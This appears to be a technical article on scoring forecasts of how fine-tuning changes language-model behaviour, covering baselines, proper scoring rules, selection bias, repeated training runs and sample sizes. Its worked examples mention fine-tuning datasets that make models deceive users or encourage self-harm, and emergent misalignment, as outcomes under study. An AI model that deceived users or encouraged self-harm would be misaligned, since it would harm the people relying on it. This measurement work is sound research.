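After the researchers made their predictions, Ye and colleagues showed them each dataset's intended behaviour and three of the trained model's answers, then asked, "How surprising is it that this data produced this behavior?" On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 2.7 for the datasets that all three models had identified and 3.4 for those that none had.

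The trend is in the expected direction but weak. The rank correlation was 0.21, so the models' errors accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the ranked ratings. The correlation fell to 0.15 when Ye and colleagues also gave the models credit for naming other behaviours that the dataset had caused.

The ratings are hard to trust because the raters already knew the answer. Knowing an outcome makes it seem more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. This may have affected the people who dismissed emergent misalignment as obvious. Ye and colleagues' study could also have been biased in the other direction. A researcher who has just guessed wrong has a reason to call the right answer surprising, and three examples of the behaviour can make a weak effect look dramatic. One dataset in the collection was designed to make the model encourage self-harm, but only 5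 of 80 test answers showed any sign of this.

The researchers also rated only outcomes that had happened, so their ratings had nothing to be compared with. A researcher who gave every true result a 4 might have given every false one a 4 too. The survey on emergent misalignment avoided both problems by asking for ratings in advance and including invented outcomes.

Probabilities given in advance would be better still, because nobody would have to remember what they used to think. If an expert panel's median probability for a behaviour is 5%, and the behaviour appears, its surprise is log₂(1/0.05) = 4.3 bits. If the median were 50%, the surprise would be 1 bit.

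### Sealing the baseline

The judge should settle every detail of the baseline before the experiment and store a dated copy where nobody can change it. For a base rate, this means naming the earlier cases it comes from. In Żatuchin's data on project management tools, the brands used for training appeared in 17% of cases and the new ones in 100%. Anyone who chose between those figures after the experiment could make almost any forecaster look good or bad. For a language model, the judge should record the version, the prompt, the number of answers and any correction to the probabilities.

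An outside record of when the forecasts were fixed is also useful. Żatuchin publicly registered the October test before collecting the answers, but fixed the forecasts for the other rounds without registering them, so readers have to trust the dates given for those rounds.

The baseline and the forecaster should also have information from the same period. In Żatuchin's last round, in November, the main forecast used answers collected in October, while the baseline used brand shares from September. The forecast beat the baseline by 0.031 to 0.104, so the one-month gap is very unlikely to have changed the result, though it could have if the scores had been closer.

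A judge who plans to use several baselines should say in advance which one will decide the result. Otherwise a developer that beats the constant forecast but loses to the expert panel will report only the first comparison. Each forecaster's relative score is then their own score minus the chosen baseline's score on the same questions.

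## Giving credit for surprising predictions without rewarding exaggeration

Suppose the sealed baseline gives a 5% chance that the car-maintenance answers will make the model deceive users more often. A forecaster who says 60% and turns out to be right has told the judge much more than one who says 98% about a behaviour the baseline already put at 95%, so the judge would like the first forecast to score higher. Counting surprising outcomes more heavily would do this, but it would also reward forecasters for exaggerating.

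### Weighting outcomes by surprise

With a baseline probability of 5%, deception carries log₂(1/0.05) = 4.32 bits of surprise if it appears and log₂(1/0.95) = 0.074 bits if it doesn't. If the judge multiplies each forecaster's loss by the surprise of the outcome, the loss when deception appears gets 58 times the weight of the loss when it doesn't. Forecasters will then report a higher probability of deception than they believe, to reduce the more heavily weighted loss.

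To see by how much, let q be the forecaster's belief, w₁ and w₀ the weights for "yes" and "no", and L(p, y) the loss under any proper score. The forecaster expects to lose

q × w₁ × L(p, 1) + (1 − q) × w₀ × L(p, 0)

Dividing this by q × w₁ + (1 − q) × w₀, which doesn't depend on the report, gives the ordinary expected loss of someone who believes

q × w₁ / (q × w₁ + (1 − q) × w₀)

Since the original score is proper, this is also the best report. A forecaster who believes the probability is 20% should therefore report 0.864/(0.864 + 0.059) = 94%.

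| Belief | Best report |
|---|---|
| 1% | 37% |
| 5% | 75% |
| 20% | 94% |
| 60% | 99% |

Even a forecaster who agrees with the baseline does best by saying 75%. If deception then appears, the judge will credit this forecaster with foreseeing something they thought very unlikely.

The best report is still proportional to weight times belief when there are any number of outcomes or the forecast is numerical. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) attributes the general proof to Gneiting and Ranjan and explores its consequences. The dilemma is that if people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy.

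They simulated 10,000 cases of a quantity whose variance was one-third predictable and two-thirds random. An informed forecaster knew the predictable part, while an uninformed one knew only the overall distribution. An "extremist" knew what the informed forecaster knew but added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. The table gives each forecaster's average loss, so lower is better.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes | Log loss, all cases | Log loss, highest 5% of outcomes |
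|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Uninformed | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the top 5% of outcomes. Scoring only those outcomes gives every other outcome a weight of zero.

Real data can produce equally strange results. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. A model that allowed for changing volatility had the best average scores over the whole period, but a simpler model beat it on the most extreme tenth of quarters. When scored only on quarters with extreme inflation, all four models even seemed better at forecasting four quarters ahead than at forecasting the current quarter.

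Lerch and colleagues also cite Denrell and Fang (2010), who studied a *Wall Street Journal* survey of economic forecasts and found that forecasters who did better on the extreme cases tended to do worse overall. Someone who hires a forecaster for predicting the last shocking result may therefore be hiring one who predicts shocking results all the time.

The problem is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. In the simulation, the informed forecaster won even on the top 5% if the predictable part was large enough. Side effects of fine-tuning are probably closer to the hard case, because both researchers and language models have predicted them poorly.

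### Subtracting the baseline's log score

The judge can instead subtract the baseline's log score from the forecaster's. If p(y) and b(y) are the probabilities that the forecaster and the baseline gave to what happened, then

relative log score = log₂ p(y) − log₂ b(y) = log₂(p(y)/b(y))

A forecast of 60% against a baseline of 5% scores log₂(0.60/0.05) = 3.6 bits if the behaviour appears and −1.2 bits if it doesn't. A forecast of 98% against a baseline of 95% scores only 0.04 bits if the behaviour appears.

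This score is strictly proper. A forecaster with beliefs q(y) expects to score

Σ q(y) log₂ p(y) − Σ q(y) log₂ b(y)

The judge sealed the baseline in advance, so the forecaster's report can't change the second sum. The first sum is the ordinary expected log score, which is highest when the forecaster reports exactly what they believe.

Now let q be the true distribution. Adding and subtracting Σ q(y) log₂ q(y) gives

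expected relative log score = KL(truth, baseline) − KL(truth, forecast)

The first term is the credit available, which depends on how wrong the baseline is. The second is the credit the forecaster loses through errors in their own forecast. If the baseline is exactly right, a forecaster can't earn credit on average by disagreeing with it.

In the table below, the last column assumes that the forecaster's probability is correct.

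| Baseline | Forecast | Score if the behaviour appears | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | +3.58 | −1.25 | 1.65 |
| 50% | 60% | +0.26 | −0.32 | 0.03 |
| 95% | 98% | +0.04 | −1.32 | 0.02 |
| 95% | 40% | −1.25 | +3.58 | 1.65 |

The last row shows that a forecaster can earn just as much by doubting a behaviour that everyone expects.

Exaggerating now lowers a forecaster's expected score. The forecaster who believes 20% expects to gain 0.20 bits by reporting it, and to lose 2.34 bits by reporting the 94% that was best under the surprise weights. Someone who agrees with the 5% baseline but reports 60% to look brilliant will gain 3.6 bits on about one question in 20 and lose 1.2 bits on each of the others, an average loss of about one bit per question.

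Scoring a forecast by how much it improves on the baseline's Brier score is also proper. A forecaster who knows the true chance q and reports it expects to gain (q − b)², where b is the baseline's probability. But this gives very little credit for foreseeing rare failures. Suppose the baseline puts a failure at 0.1% and the true chance is 5%. The forecaster expects to gain 0.0024, about a quarter of the gain from correctly forecasting 60% when the baseline is 50%. On the log score, the expected gains are 0.21 bits for the rare failure and 0.03 bits for the 60% event.

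The forecasts of hidden biases in *From Data to Behavior* show how much the available credit can vary. On the Ronald Reagan data, the paper's method scored 1.20 bits per answer better than a forecast of no change, even though the rate it predicted was far too low. Its almost perfect forecast for the UK gained only 0.035 bits, because training barely changed the rate. On New York City, it scored 0.48 bits worse than the forecast of no change.

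### Paying at the baseline's odds

The relative log score can also be understood as the result of a bet. A gambler bets at the baseline's odds, dividing all their money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to their forecast. With a forecast of 60% and a baseline of 5%, their money is multiplied by 0.60/0.05 = 12 if the behaviour appears and by 0.40/0.95 = 0.42 if it doesn't. The relative log score is the base-2 logarithm of that multiple.

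The logarithm is essential. If the judge paid out the multiple itself, the expected payment would be

q × p/b + (1 − q) × (1 − p)/(1 − b)

which is a straight line in p. A forecaster who believed 6% against a baseline of 5% would then do best by reporting 100%.

Earthquake researchers have used a different betting score, the parimutuel gambling score, which has a similar problem. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) examine it in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*. The score divides the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome by the average probability across all competing forecasts, including their own, and subtracts 1. It was meant to reward forecasters for beating the others or a reference model.

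Suppose the true chance of an earthquake is 0.1% and the reference model says 0.4%. A correct forecast of 0.1% has an expected gambling score of 0.00090, while a forecast of 0% has one of 0.00100, because understating the risk also lowers the average that the judge divides by. Serafini and colleagues compared a correct forecast with one that gave a third of the true chance, using 10,000 locations, a true chance of 0.1% and a reference of 0.5%. The gambling score showed a statistically clear preference for the wrong forecast 33% of the time and for the correct one less than 0.01% of the time.

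When three or more forecasters compete directly, the score favours whoever disagrees with the others. For example, if the true chance is 0.1% and two forecasters say 0.1% and 0.3%, a third can beat the correct forecast by saying 0%. Serafini and colleagues trace these problems to each forecaster's score depending on the other forecasts. The relative log score also has this dependence, but it is harmless there because the judge subtracts a number that the forecaster cannot influence.

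### Weights fixed in advance

A judge may still want some questions to count more, perhaps because deception matters more than bad grammar. This is safe if the weight depends only on the question, not on the outcome, since a proper score multiplied by a positive number stays proper, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes.

With a weight of 3, the 60% forecast against a 5% baseline would earn 10.8 bits if the event happened and lose 3.7 if it didn't. The forecaster has more at stake but no reason to change the forecast. The judge could even base the weight on the baseline, for example by doubling the weight of every question with a baseline below 10%, because the baseline is set before the outcome is known. Surprise weights fail because the judge can't know them until the experiment is over.

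But doubling the weight of those questions would usually be unnecessary, because the relative log score already lets a forecaster earn more credit where a confident baseline is badly wrong and none where it is right. Fixed weights are better used to express how much a behaviour matters.

### Emphasising part of the range

For a numerical forecast, a judge who cares mainly about high values can score every case and give more weight to the CRPS's high thresholds. Lerch and colleagues did this in their simulation, counting only thresholds above the top 5% mark. The informed forecaster again scored best, at 0.018, compared with 0.019 for the uninformed forecaster and 0.575 for the extremist.

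Two versions of the log score do something similar. Suppose the judge cares about rates of deceptive answers above 10%. A forecaster gives an 80% chance that the rate will be below 10%, a 15% chance that it will be between 10% and 30%, and a 5% chance that it will be higher.

- The censored score treats everything below 10% as a single outcome. If the rate is 3%, the forecaster scores log₂ 0.80 = −0.32 bits, however they spread the 80% over the low rates. If the rate is 40%, they score log₂ 0.05 = −4.32 bits.
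- The conditional score ignores results below 10%. If the rate is 40%, it asks only how the forecaster divided the probability above 10%, and gives log₂(0.05/0.20) = −2 bits.

Both scores are proper, but the conditional score doesn't penalise false alarms. A forecaster who gave 75% to the middle range, 25% to the high range and nothing to rates below 10% would always get the same conditional score as the first forecaster. The censored score is the better choice here because it would penalise the second forecaster heavily whenever the rate was below 10%.

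All these scores become unreliable if the judge concentrates on values so extreme that few or none occur. When no results fall in that region, the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored score favour the forecast that gave it the least probability. Lerch and colleagues showed this with samples of 100 from a distribution with a heavy upper tail. As they raised the threshold, the weighted scores increasingly favoured the forecast that underestimated the tail. A regulator who emphasised only catastrophic deception rates could therefore spend years rewarding the developer who gave them the least probability.

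### Paying for improvements on the last forecast

The baseline can differ between forecasters. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) proposes a system in which forecasters take turns changing a public forecast. Each receives their own score minus the score of the forecast they replaced. In the logarithmic version, this difference is the relative log score with the previous forecast as the baseline.

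Suppose the public forecast of deception starts at 5%. Ana raises it to 30%, and Ben then raises it to 60%.

| | Deception appears | Deception doesn't appear |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (5% to 30%) | +2.58 | −0.44 |
| Ben (30% to 60%) | +1.00 | −0.81 |
| Total | +3.58 | −1.25 |

The total equals the relative log score of a single forecaster who moved straight from 5% to 60%. The intermediate scores cancel, so a sponsor pays no more for 50 forecasters than for one who ends at the same probability. If forecasters eventually become certain of the right answer, the sponsor's expected cost is the entropy of the starting forecast multiplied by the payment per bit. That entropy is 0.29 bits here if 5% was a fair starting point.

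With a fixed baseline of 5%, someone who copies Ana's 30% gets as much credit as she does. In Hanson's system, the copier gets none because the public forecast hasn't changed. The logarithmic version also suits linked questions about side effects. For example, a forecaster who knows about medical advice can change the probability that deception will spread there, given that it appears at all, without changing the public forecast of whether it appears. Hanson proved that, with three or more possible outcomes, only the logarithmic version has this property.

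Credit in Hanson's system depends on the order in which people forecast, which is a drawback for a judge. If Ben had gone first, he could have earned the whole 3.58 bits, and Ana would then have lost one bit for her honest forecast of 30%. The scores measure what each person added to the public forecast, which may differ from how much they understood. People who can forecast more than once may also gain by misleading others and then correcting the error they caused. To compare forecasters, a judge should collect sealed forecasts and score them all against the same baseline. Hanson's system is better for getting a good shared forecast.

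### Credit beyond the known settings in the 2020 competition

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier competition on predicting generalisation, in which researchers tried to separate insight from common knowledge. Entrants wrote a program that examined a trained image classifier and its training data, then produced a number. This was supposed to be higher for networks with a larger generalisation gap, meaning a larger drop in accuracy between the training images and new ones.

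Some of this is easy to guess from a network's settings, such as its depth or the learning rate used in training. If deeper networks had larger gaps, a program that simply counted layers would rank the networks well without revealing anything new. The organisers therefore used conditional mutual information. In outline, they

1. grouped the networks that shared the same values of certain settings, such as depth and learning rate;
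2. compared pairs of networks within each group, recording which had the higher number and which had the larger gap;
3. calculated how many bits the first comparison revealed about the second, and averaged this over the groups.

The layer-counting program gets no credit within a group of networks of equal depth, because it gives them all the same number. A program that correctly picks the network with the larger generalisation gap in 75% of pairs provides 0.19 bits of information per pair, if both networks are equally likely to have the larger gap. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (2021) explains that dividing this information by the uncertainty that remains once the settings are known gives a score from 0 to 1.

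Conditional mutual information equals the average relative log score of a perfectly calibrated forecaster who knows the settings and the program's output, measured against a baseline forecaster who knows only the settings. But the entrants didn't state any probabilities, so the formula uses ones calculated from the results and can't penalise overconfidence. It doesn't even penalise getting the direction wrong, because a program that is wrong in 75% of pairs reveals 0.19 bits, the same as one that is right in 75%. The measure can show whether a program's output contains new information, but it can't replace a score for forecasts.

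Later work on the same networks shows how uneven the results were. The thesis *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) compares several methods on a scale from 0 to 100. On the first practice task, three methods from the winning team scored between 0 and 5.7, while the thesis's own method scored 39.5. The method with the highest average on the held-out tasks, as far as the thesis's author knew, scored only 0.04 on this practice task.

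A prediction can provide new information without explaining why a network generalises. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) describes a method that tests each network on artificial images and uses its accuracy on them as the prediction. The method predicts very well, but it doesn't connect the generalisation gap to any property of the network.

### Question sets chosen for surprise

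Some judges who would never weight outcomes might still build a test from famous surprises, which has the same effect. If the judge is more likely to keep a question when the answer was "yes", the selection rates act as weights. Suppose the judge keeps every question on which the behaviour appeared and one in ten of the others. Among the remaining questions, behaviours with an original chance of 20% will have appeared 0.2/(0.2 + 0.08) = 71% of the time. An honest forecaster who doesn't know about the selection will look far too cautious.

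Balancing a test set can make calibrated forecasts look miscalibrated. Failures appeared in only 22% of Chen and colleagues' original cases, but half of the answers in their balanced test set are "yes". A calibrated forecast of 60% on the original cases would come true about 84% of the time on the balanced ones. Someone who forecast 22% every time, matching the original failure rate, would have a Brier score of 0.33 on the balanced set, worse than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by using the balanced set only to measure accuracy.

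Subtracting a baseline's score doesn't correct the bias from selecting questions by their outcome. Suppose 1,000 behaviours each have a 5% chance of appearing, and the baseline forecast is 5% for each. A forecaster with no insight says 10% every time. Over all 1,000 questions, this forecaster loses an average of 0.02 bits per question against the baseline. If the judge keeps only the 50 or so behaviours that appeared, the same forecaster gains one bit per question.

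The collection of surprising datasets by Ye and colleagues is useful for studying side effects, but a judge would have to be careful about turning it into a forecasting test. They started with 9,119 candidate datasets and kept the 6,575 that passed a final check for the intended behaviour. If a judge asked whether each dataset in the collection caused its intended behaviour, the answer would always be "yes". A sensible reader who gave an ordinary-looking dataset a 10% chance would lose 3.3 bits every time, while someone who had read only the description of the collection would get a perfect score.

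Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by asking which of eight behaviours a dataset was built to cause. The problem would return if a judge used only the 20% of datasets on which all three of the study's language-model auditors failed. Suppose a forecaster gives the obvious answer a 50% chance and divides the rest equally among the other seven. If the auditors all chose the obvious answer too, it must be wrong for any dataset the judge selected, and the forecaster loses 3.8 bits. Someone who knows how the judge chose the questions can rule out the obvious answer, divide the probability equally among the other seven and lose only 2.8 bits. That one-bit advantage isn't evidence that they understand the data better.

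Telling every forecaster about the selection makes the contest fairer, but then part of the score measures how well they adjust for it. It is better to choose the questions before the experiment and keep them all. Taggart considers several ways to choose cases for comparing two rainfall forecasts. Selecting hours when heavy rain fell encourages exaggeration. So does selecting hours when either system predicted heavy rain, because a system can then add a case to the comparison by changing its own forecast. Selecting only the hours when one system predicted at least 20 mm prevents the other from influencing which hours are chosen, although the first could avoid the comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm.

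A judge can apply this to side effects by selecting questions on which the baseline is confident, as long as whoever supplies the baseline has no stake in the result. The baseline will be wrong on some of these questions, and a forecaster who knows which ones can earn a lot of credit. The judge must also keep the questions on which the baseline turns out to be right, because forecasters who bet against it every time will do badly on them.

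Existing collections can still supply fair questions if the way they were selected hasn't already determined the answers. For example, a judge could ask whether each of Ye and colleagues' effects will carry over to a new model. In their tests, the same effect appeared in all five other models for 84% of the datasets that the auditors had identified correctly and 53% of those that all the auditors had missed. Those figures could serve as a baseline for forecasts about the new model.

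### Why the plain log score may be enough

When two forecasters answer the same questions, subtracting the baseline changes both log scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect who wins or by how much. The ordinary log score therefore already gives the bold forecaster credit for a surprising success. Subtracting the baseline makes that credit easier to see, because a prediction anyone could have made scores zero. It also helps when comparing forecasters who answered different questions.

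Lerch and colleagues also give a statistical reason to doubt that extra weighting would help, based on the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic theorem about choosing between two explanations of the same data. Suppose one of two forecasters has the right probabilities. By this theorem, for any given risk of wrongly rejecting the first forecaster, the test most likely to correctly recognise the second compares the probabilities that each gave to everything that happened. The logarithm of the ratio between those probabilities is the difference between the forecasters' total log scores.

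Suppose a cautious forecaster gives each of 40 unrelated datasets a 5% chance of causing deception, and a bold one gives each a 20% chance. The bold forecaster gains 2 bits relative to the cautious one for each dataset that causes deception and loses 0.25 bits for each that doesn't. The bold forecaster wins on the log score if at least five datasets cause deception. If the judge multiplies each gain or loss by how surprising the outcome was under the 5% forecast, the bold forecaster needs only one.

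| Chance that the wrong forecaster wins | Plain log score | Weighted by surprise |
|---|---|---|
| If the true rate is 5% | 5% | 87% |
| If the true rate is 20% | 8% | 0.01% |

Under the weighted score, a bold forecaster who is right almost never loses, but only because the bold forecaster nearly always wins. By the theorem, any rule that misses a correct bold forecaster less often than the plain log score does here must also wrongly pick the bold forecaster more often. A judge who worries more about overlooking real insight can require three appearances instead of five, which makes the trade-off explicit without changing the score.

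Simulations by Lerch and colleagues suggest that the proper weighted scores often don't improve on the plain log score either. They compared a correct bell-curve forecast with one that had the same mean and variance but heavier tails. Even when they focused on extreme values in the lower tail, a test based on the plain log score distinguished the two forecasts much better than tests based on the weighted scores.

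The theorem applies only when one of the forecasters is exactly right. Lerch and colleagues also compared pairs of forecasts that were both wrong and differed only in the upper half of the range. As the threshold rose, the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored score became better at picking the less wrong forecast if the true distribution had a light tail, but worse if it had a heavy one. A judge rarely knows beforehand which kind of tail the true distribution has, so the plain log score is the safer default for deciding who predicts better.

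A regulator might have another reason to use a weighted score. Two developers could be equally good at predicting deception rates overall, even if one is better at predicting whether the rate will exceed 10%. If the decision to release a model depends on that threshold, the regulator can ask about it as a separate yes/no question and report the relative log score for that question alone.

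## Flukes, repeated runs and how many questions are needed

If a forecaster puts the chance of deception at 60%, the baseline probability is 5% and the test finds deception, the forecaster earns 3.6 bits. But the test can be wrong, and a surprising result is more likely than an expected one to be a mistake.

Suppose 5% of datasets make a model more deceptive. The judge's test detects 80% of these effects and gives a false alarm on 2.5% of the other datasets. Out of 1,000 datasets, 50 have the effect, and the test finds 40 of them. It also gives about 24 false alarms among the other 950, so only 63% of the positive results are real. If half of all datasets had the effect, about 97% of the positive results would be real.

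The judge can check a positive result by training the model again on the same data with a new random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Of the 40 real effects, 32 should appear again, compared with fewer than one of the 24 false alarms. A second positive result raises the chance that the effect is real to 98%. A negative one lowers it only to 26%, because the test misses one real effect in five.

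This works only if the two runs can't share a mistake. A second judge model that rereads the first run's answers may catch a misreading, but it can't show that the training run was unusual. A flaw in the test, such as a threshold that ordinary data can pass, would affect both runs. Ye and colleagues guarded against this in the new release of their collection by fine-tuning 40 models on random samples of ordinary data and requiring a side effect's score to be at least three standard deviations above those models' average.

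Testing for many behaviours also produces flukes. If a dataset has no side effects and the judge tests for 18, each with an independent 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37%.

### Do surprising side effects last?

A large search is likely to find lucky training runs as well as real effects. In one of their search methods, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on about 190,000 datasets. They later retrained on each of 540 datasets that this method contributed to the new release. Only 66% passed the strict test for their intended behaviour a second time, and 75% passed the older, easier test.

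Some of the third of effects that failed the strict test may have been real. If the test had the 80% detection rate and 2.5% false-alarm rate of the example, a 66% pass rate would imply that about 82% of the effects were real. Nobody knows the test's actual detection rate, and if it were 66%, all the effects could be real. Ye and colleagues report that the effects that disappeared were mostly weak ones, but the evidence for this is thin, since the median original score was 0.089 for the effects that disappeared and 0.103 for those that lasted.

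Only 53% of the effects that all three auditors missed carried over to all five other models, compared with 84% of the effects they predicted. Flukes might also help explain this gap. But a fluke in the original model would rarely reappear in five others, so most of the effects in that 53% are probably real. However, this comparison used a threshold that ordinary data can sometimes pass.

The other 47% may include many real effects too. An effect with an independent 90% chance of appearing in each model would appear in all five only 59% of the time. Some effects may also depend on which model the search used. Other differences between the datasets could explain part of the gap. Of the datasets designed to make a model speak as if it were the 19th century, 85% worked on all five models, compared with 55% of those designed to encourage drunk driving.

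### Identical training, different behaviour

Even a real effect can vary from one training run to the next. The classic demonstration is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), which fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier added on top of BERT.

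All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test questions, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. A forecast of 60% could have looked accurate or badly wrong depending on which run the judge happened to test. Results were much more consistent for most other kinds of sentence in the same test.

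Larger differences can come from pretraining, the training before fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), Yang and Park pretrained 278 small models on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test of generalisation mixed the two groups.

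The models' errors at the end of pretraining fell within a 5% band, but their best accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Accuracy varied much less between repeated runs when seven of the models were fine-tuned 14 times each, except for models on the borderline between generalising and not. Pretraining error was a poor predictor of which models would do well, since only two of the 15 best were among the 27 with the lowest error. A simple measurement of the models' internal representations before fine-tuning was a better predictor, and seven of the 15 best were in its top tenth. A forecaster who can examine the model may therefore be able to predict some of the variation that would otherwise look like luck.

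These were tiny models on an artificial task, so the size of the effect may differ in commercial models. But the experiment shows that repeated fine-tuning captures only part of the variation. A developer asking about one particular model can just repeat the fine-tuning, but a claim about models in general requires several separately pretrained ones.

In fine-tuned language models, the direction of a change can be more reliable than its size. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes training five copies of each model on each dataset. Fine-tuning always made the models substantially more harmful, but in the most extreme case the harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

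Adding test questions doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that scores varied between runs by roughly twice the error bar researchers usually quote. If the limited number of questions gives a standard error of 3.2 percentage points and training adds 6.4, the combined standard error is 7.2 points. Doubling the number of questions would reduce it only to 6.8.

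### Rules for settling the question

The judge can reduce the role of luck by training several times and averaging the forecast's Brier score over the runs. The best forecast is then the share of runs in which the behaviour appears. Suppose deception appears in three runs out of five. A forecast of 60% scores 0.24 and a forecast of 95% scores 0.36. If the judge had picked one of those runs at random, the 95% forecast would have had a 60% chance of winning.

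The forecaster needs to know how the judge will combine the runs. Someone who believes that each run has an independent 60% chance of showing deception should give very different answers under different rules:

| The judge records "yes" if deception appears in | Honest forecast |
|---|---|
| One run, the only one | 60% |
| Both of two runs | 36% |
| At least one of two runs | 84% |
| At least three of five runs | 68% |

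A judge may want to save money by repeating only the surprising positive results. This is acceptable if the forecasters know about it, but it makes a recorded "yes" less likely. In the opening example, the judge would record "yes" for 6.4% of datasets after one run, and for 3.3% if a second run had to confirm every positive result. The sealed baseline must predict the outcome recorded under this rule, or forecasters will earn credit just for taking the rule into account.

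The choice of judge model also matters. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that measured rates of emergent misalignment depend on the test questions, the judge and the threshold. In Ye and colleagues' data, two judge models' scores had a correlation of 0.96 across datasets, yet 511 of the 7,538 datasets that passed with the first judge failed when the second scored the same answers against its own threshold. Many effects were weak, so a small change in score could reverse the result.

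The judge should therefore specify the exact model version, its instructions, the test prompts and the threshold before training starts. Keeping the trained model's answers lets other people check the decision later.

The judge must also announce beforehand whether predictions of unintended behaviours will count, because several answers are usually correct. Of the datasets that caused their intended behaviour again on retraining, 96% also caused at least one other behaviour, and the average was four others.

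### Is one forecaster really better?

To compare two forecasters, the judge subtracts one's score from the other's on every question. With n independent questions, the test is

z = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

The denominator is the standard error, the typical amount by which luck moves the average. If the forecasters are equally good, z will fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time.

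Subtracting one forecaster's score from the other's on each question removes much of the luck they share. Suppose two forecasters answer 100 questions and their average Brier scores differ by 0.03. Each forecaster's scores have a standard deviation of 0.30, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.9 because both find the same questions hard. If the judge treats the averages as unrelated, the standard error is 0.042 and z is 0.7. If the judge uses the paired differences, the standard error is 0.013 and z is 2.2. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired method for comparing language models, and Alur and colleagues use a version of it for forecasters. They point out that it can detect a forecaster who is slightly better on every question, which separate error bars would probably miss.

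For the Brier score, the judge can estimate the standard error before any results arrive. MacKay shows that, for independent questions, it is at most the root-mean-square difference between the two forecasters' probabilities, divided by the square root of the number of questions. If that difference is 10 percentage points over 100 questions, the standard error is at most 0.01, so a gap of more than 0.02 between their scores is good evidence of a real difference.

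Smaller gaps can easily be due to luck. MacKay calculates that, over 100 questions with true probabilities close to 50%, a forecaster who is always 10 points off has a 16% chance of beating one who knows those probabilities. Over 400 questions, the chance falls to 2%.

### Questions that share their luck

The formula for z fails if the answers are correlated. Suppose a judge asks about eight behaviours for each of 100 datasets. If one training run makes the model broadly misaligned, several answers become "yes", and a forecaster who expected that gains on all of them, so the 800 questions provide less evidence than 800 separate training runs would.

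The judge can correct for the correlation between questions about the same dataset by adding up the differences for each dataset and treating the 100 totals as the observations. With 8 questions per dataset and a correlation of 0.3 between their differences, the variance of the average is 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1 times as large as the simple formula gives. The 800 questions then provide about as much information as 258 independent ones.

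Real corrections can be larger. Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40–60% too small. If the standard error is 50% too small, a reported z of 2.5 should be 1.25, which is weak evidence.

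The number of question groups also limits what a test can show. The 648 forecasts in each round of Żatuchin's brand study came from only nine families of questions and their translations. Żatuchin therefore estimated uncertainty by resampling whole families, and warns that the result is approximate with so few. In the October test, the main forecast beat the baselines in all nine families. If the main forecast and a baseline were equally likely to win each family, one of them would win all nine by luck 0.4% of the time, and adding more translations couldn't lower that figure.

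### How many questions?

Suppose a forecaster's true advantage over the baseline is 0.1 bits per question, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1 bit. The judge wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the advantage, and a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. Miller gives the standard formula for independent questions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / advantage² = 7.84 × 1 / 0.01 = 784

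The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the advantage to 0.05 bits would quadruple the number of questions needed to 3,136. With only 100 questions, the judge could reliably detect only an advantage of 0.28 bits or more. If the judge asks eight related questions about each dataset, as in the example above, the judge needs about 2,430 questions on 304 datasets instead of 784 questions.

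A forecaster who is right to disagree strongly with the baseline needs far fewer questions to show it. A forecaster who correctly gives 60% when the baseline gives 50% gains only 0.03 bits per question on average, and it takes about 760 questions to show this. If the baseline gives 5%, the average gain is 1.65 bits and about 16 questions are enough, although the formula is only rough for so few. A judge is unlikely to find many questions on which a sensible baseline is that badly wrong.

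Training runs are often the main expense, and a judge comparing forecasters should usually use each one on a new dataset. Miller gives an example with repeated answers to the same test question, where two-thirds of the variance comes from randomness in the answer and the rest from differences between questions. If the same proportions hold for training runs and datasets, one run on each of 200 datasets gives a variance 25% lower than two runs on each of 100. Repeated runs are better when the judge needs to know whether a particular effect is real, for instance because a regulator may block a model's release over it.

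### Luck among many forecasters

All these calculations assume that the judge chose the two forecasters before seeing their scores, so they don't apply to a winner picked out of a large contest. Suppose 100 people with no special insight each predict a different side effect, and each effect has an independent 5% chance of appearing. There is a 99.4% chance that at least one person is right, a 22% chance that at least one is right twice in a row, and a 1.2% chance that at least one is right three times in a row.

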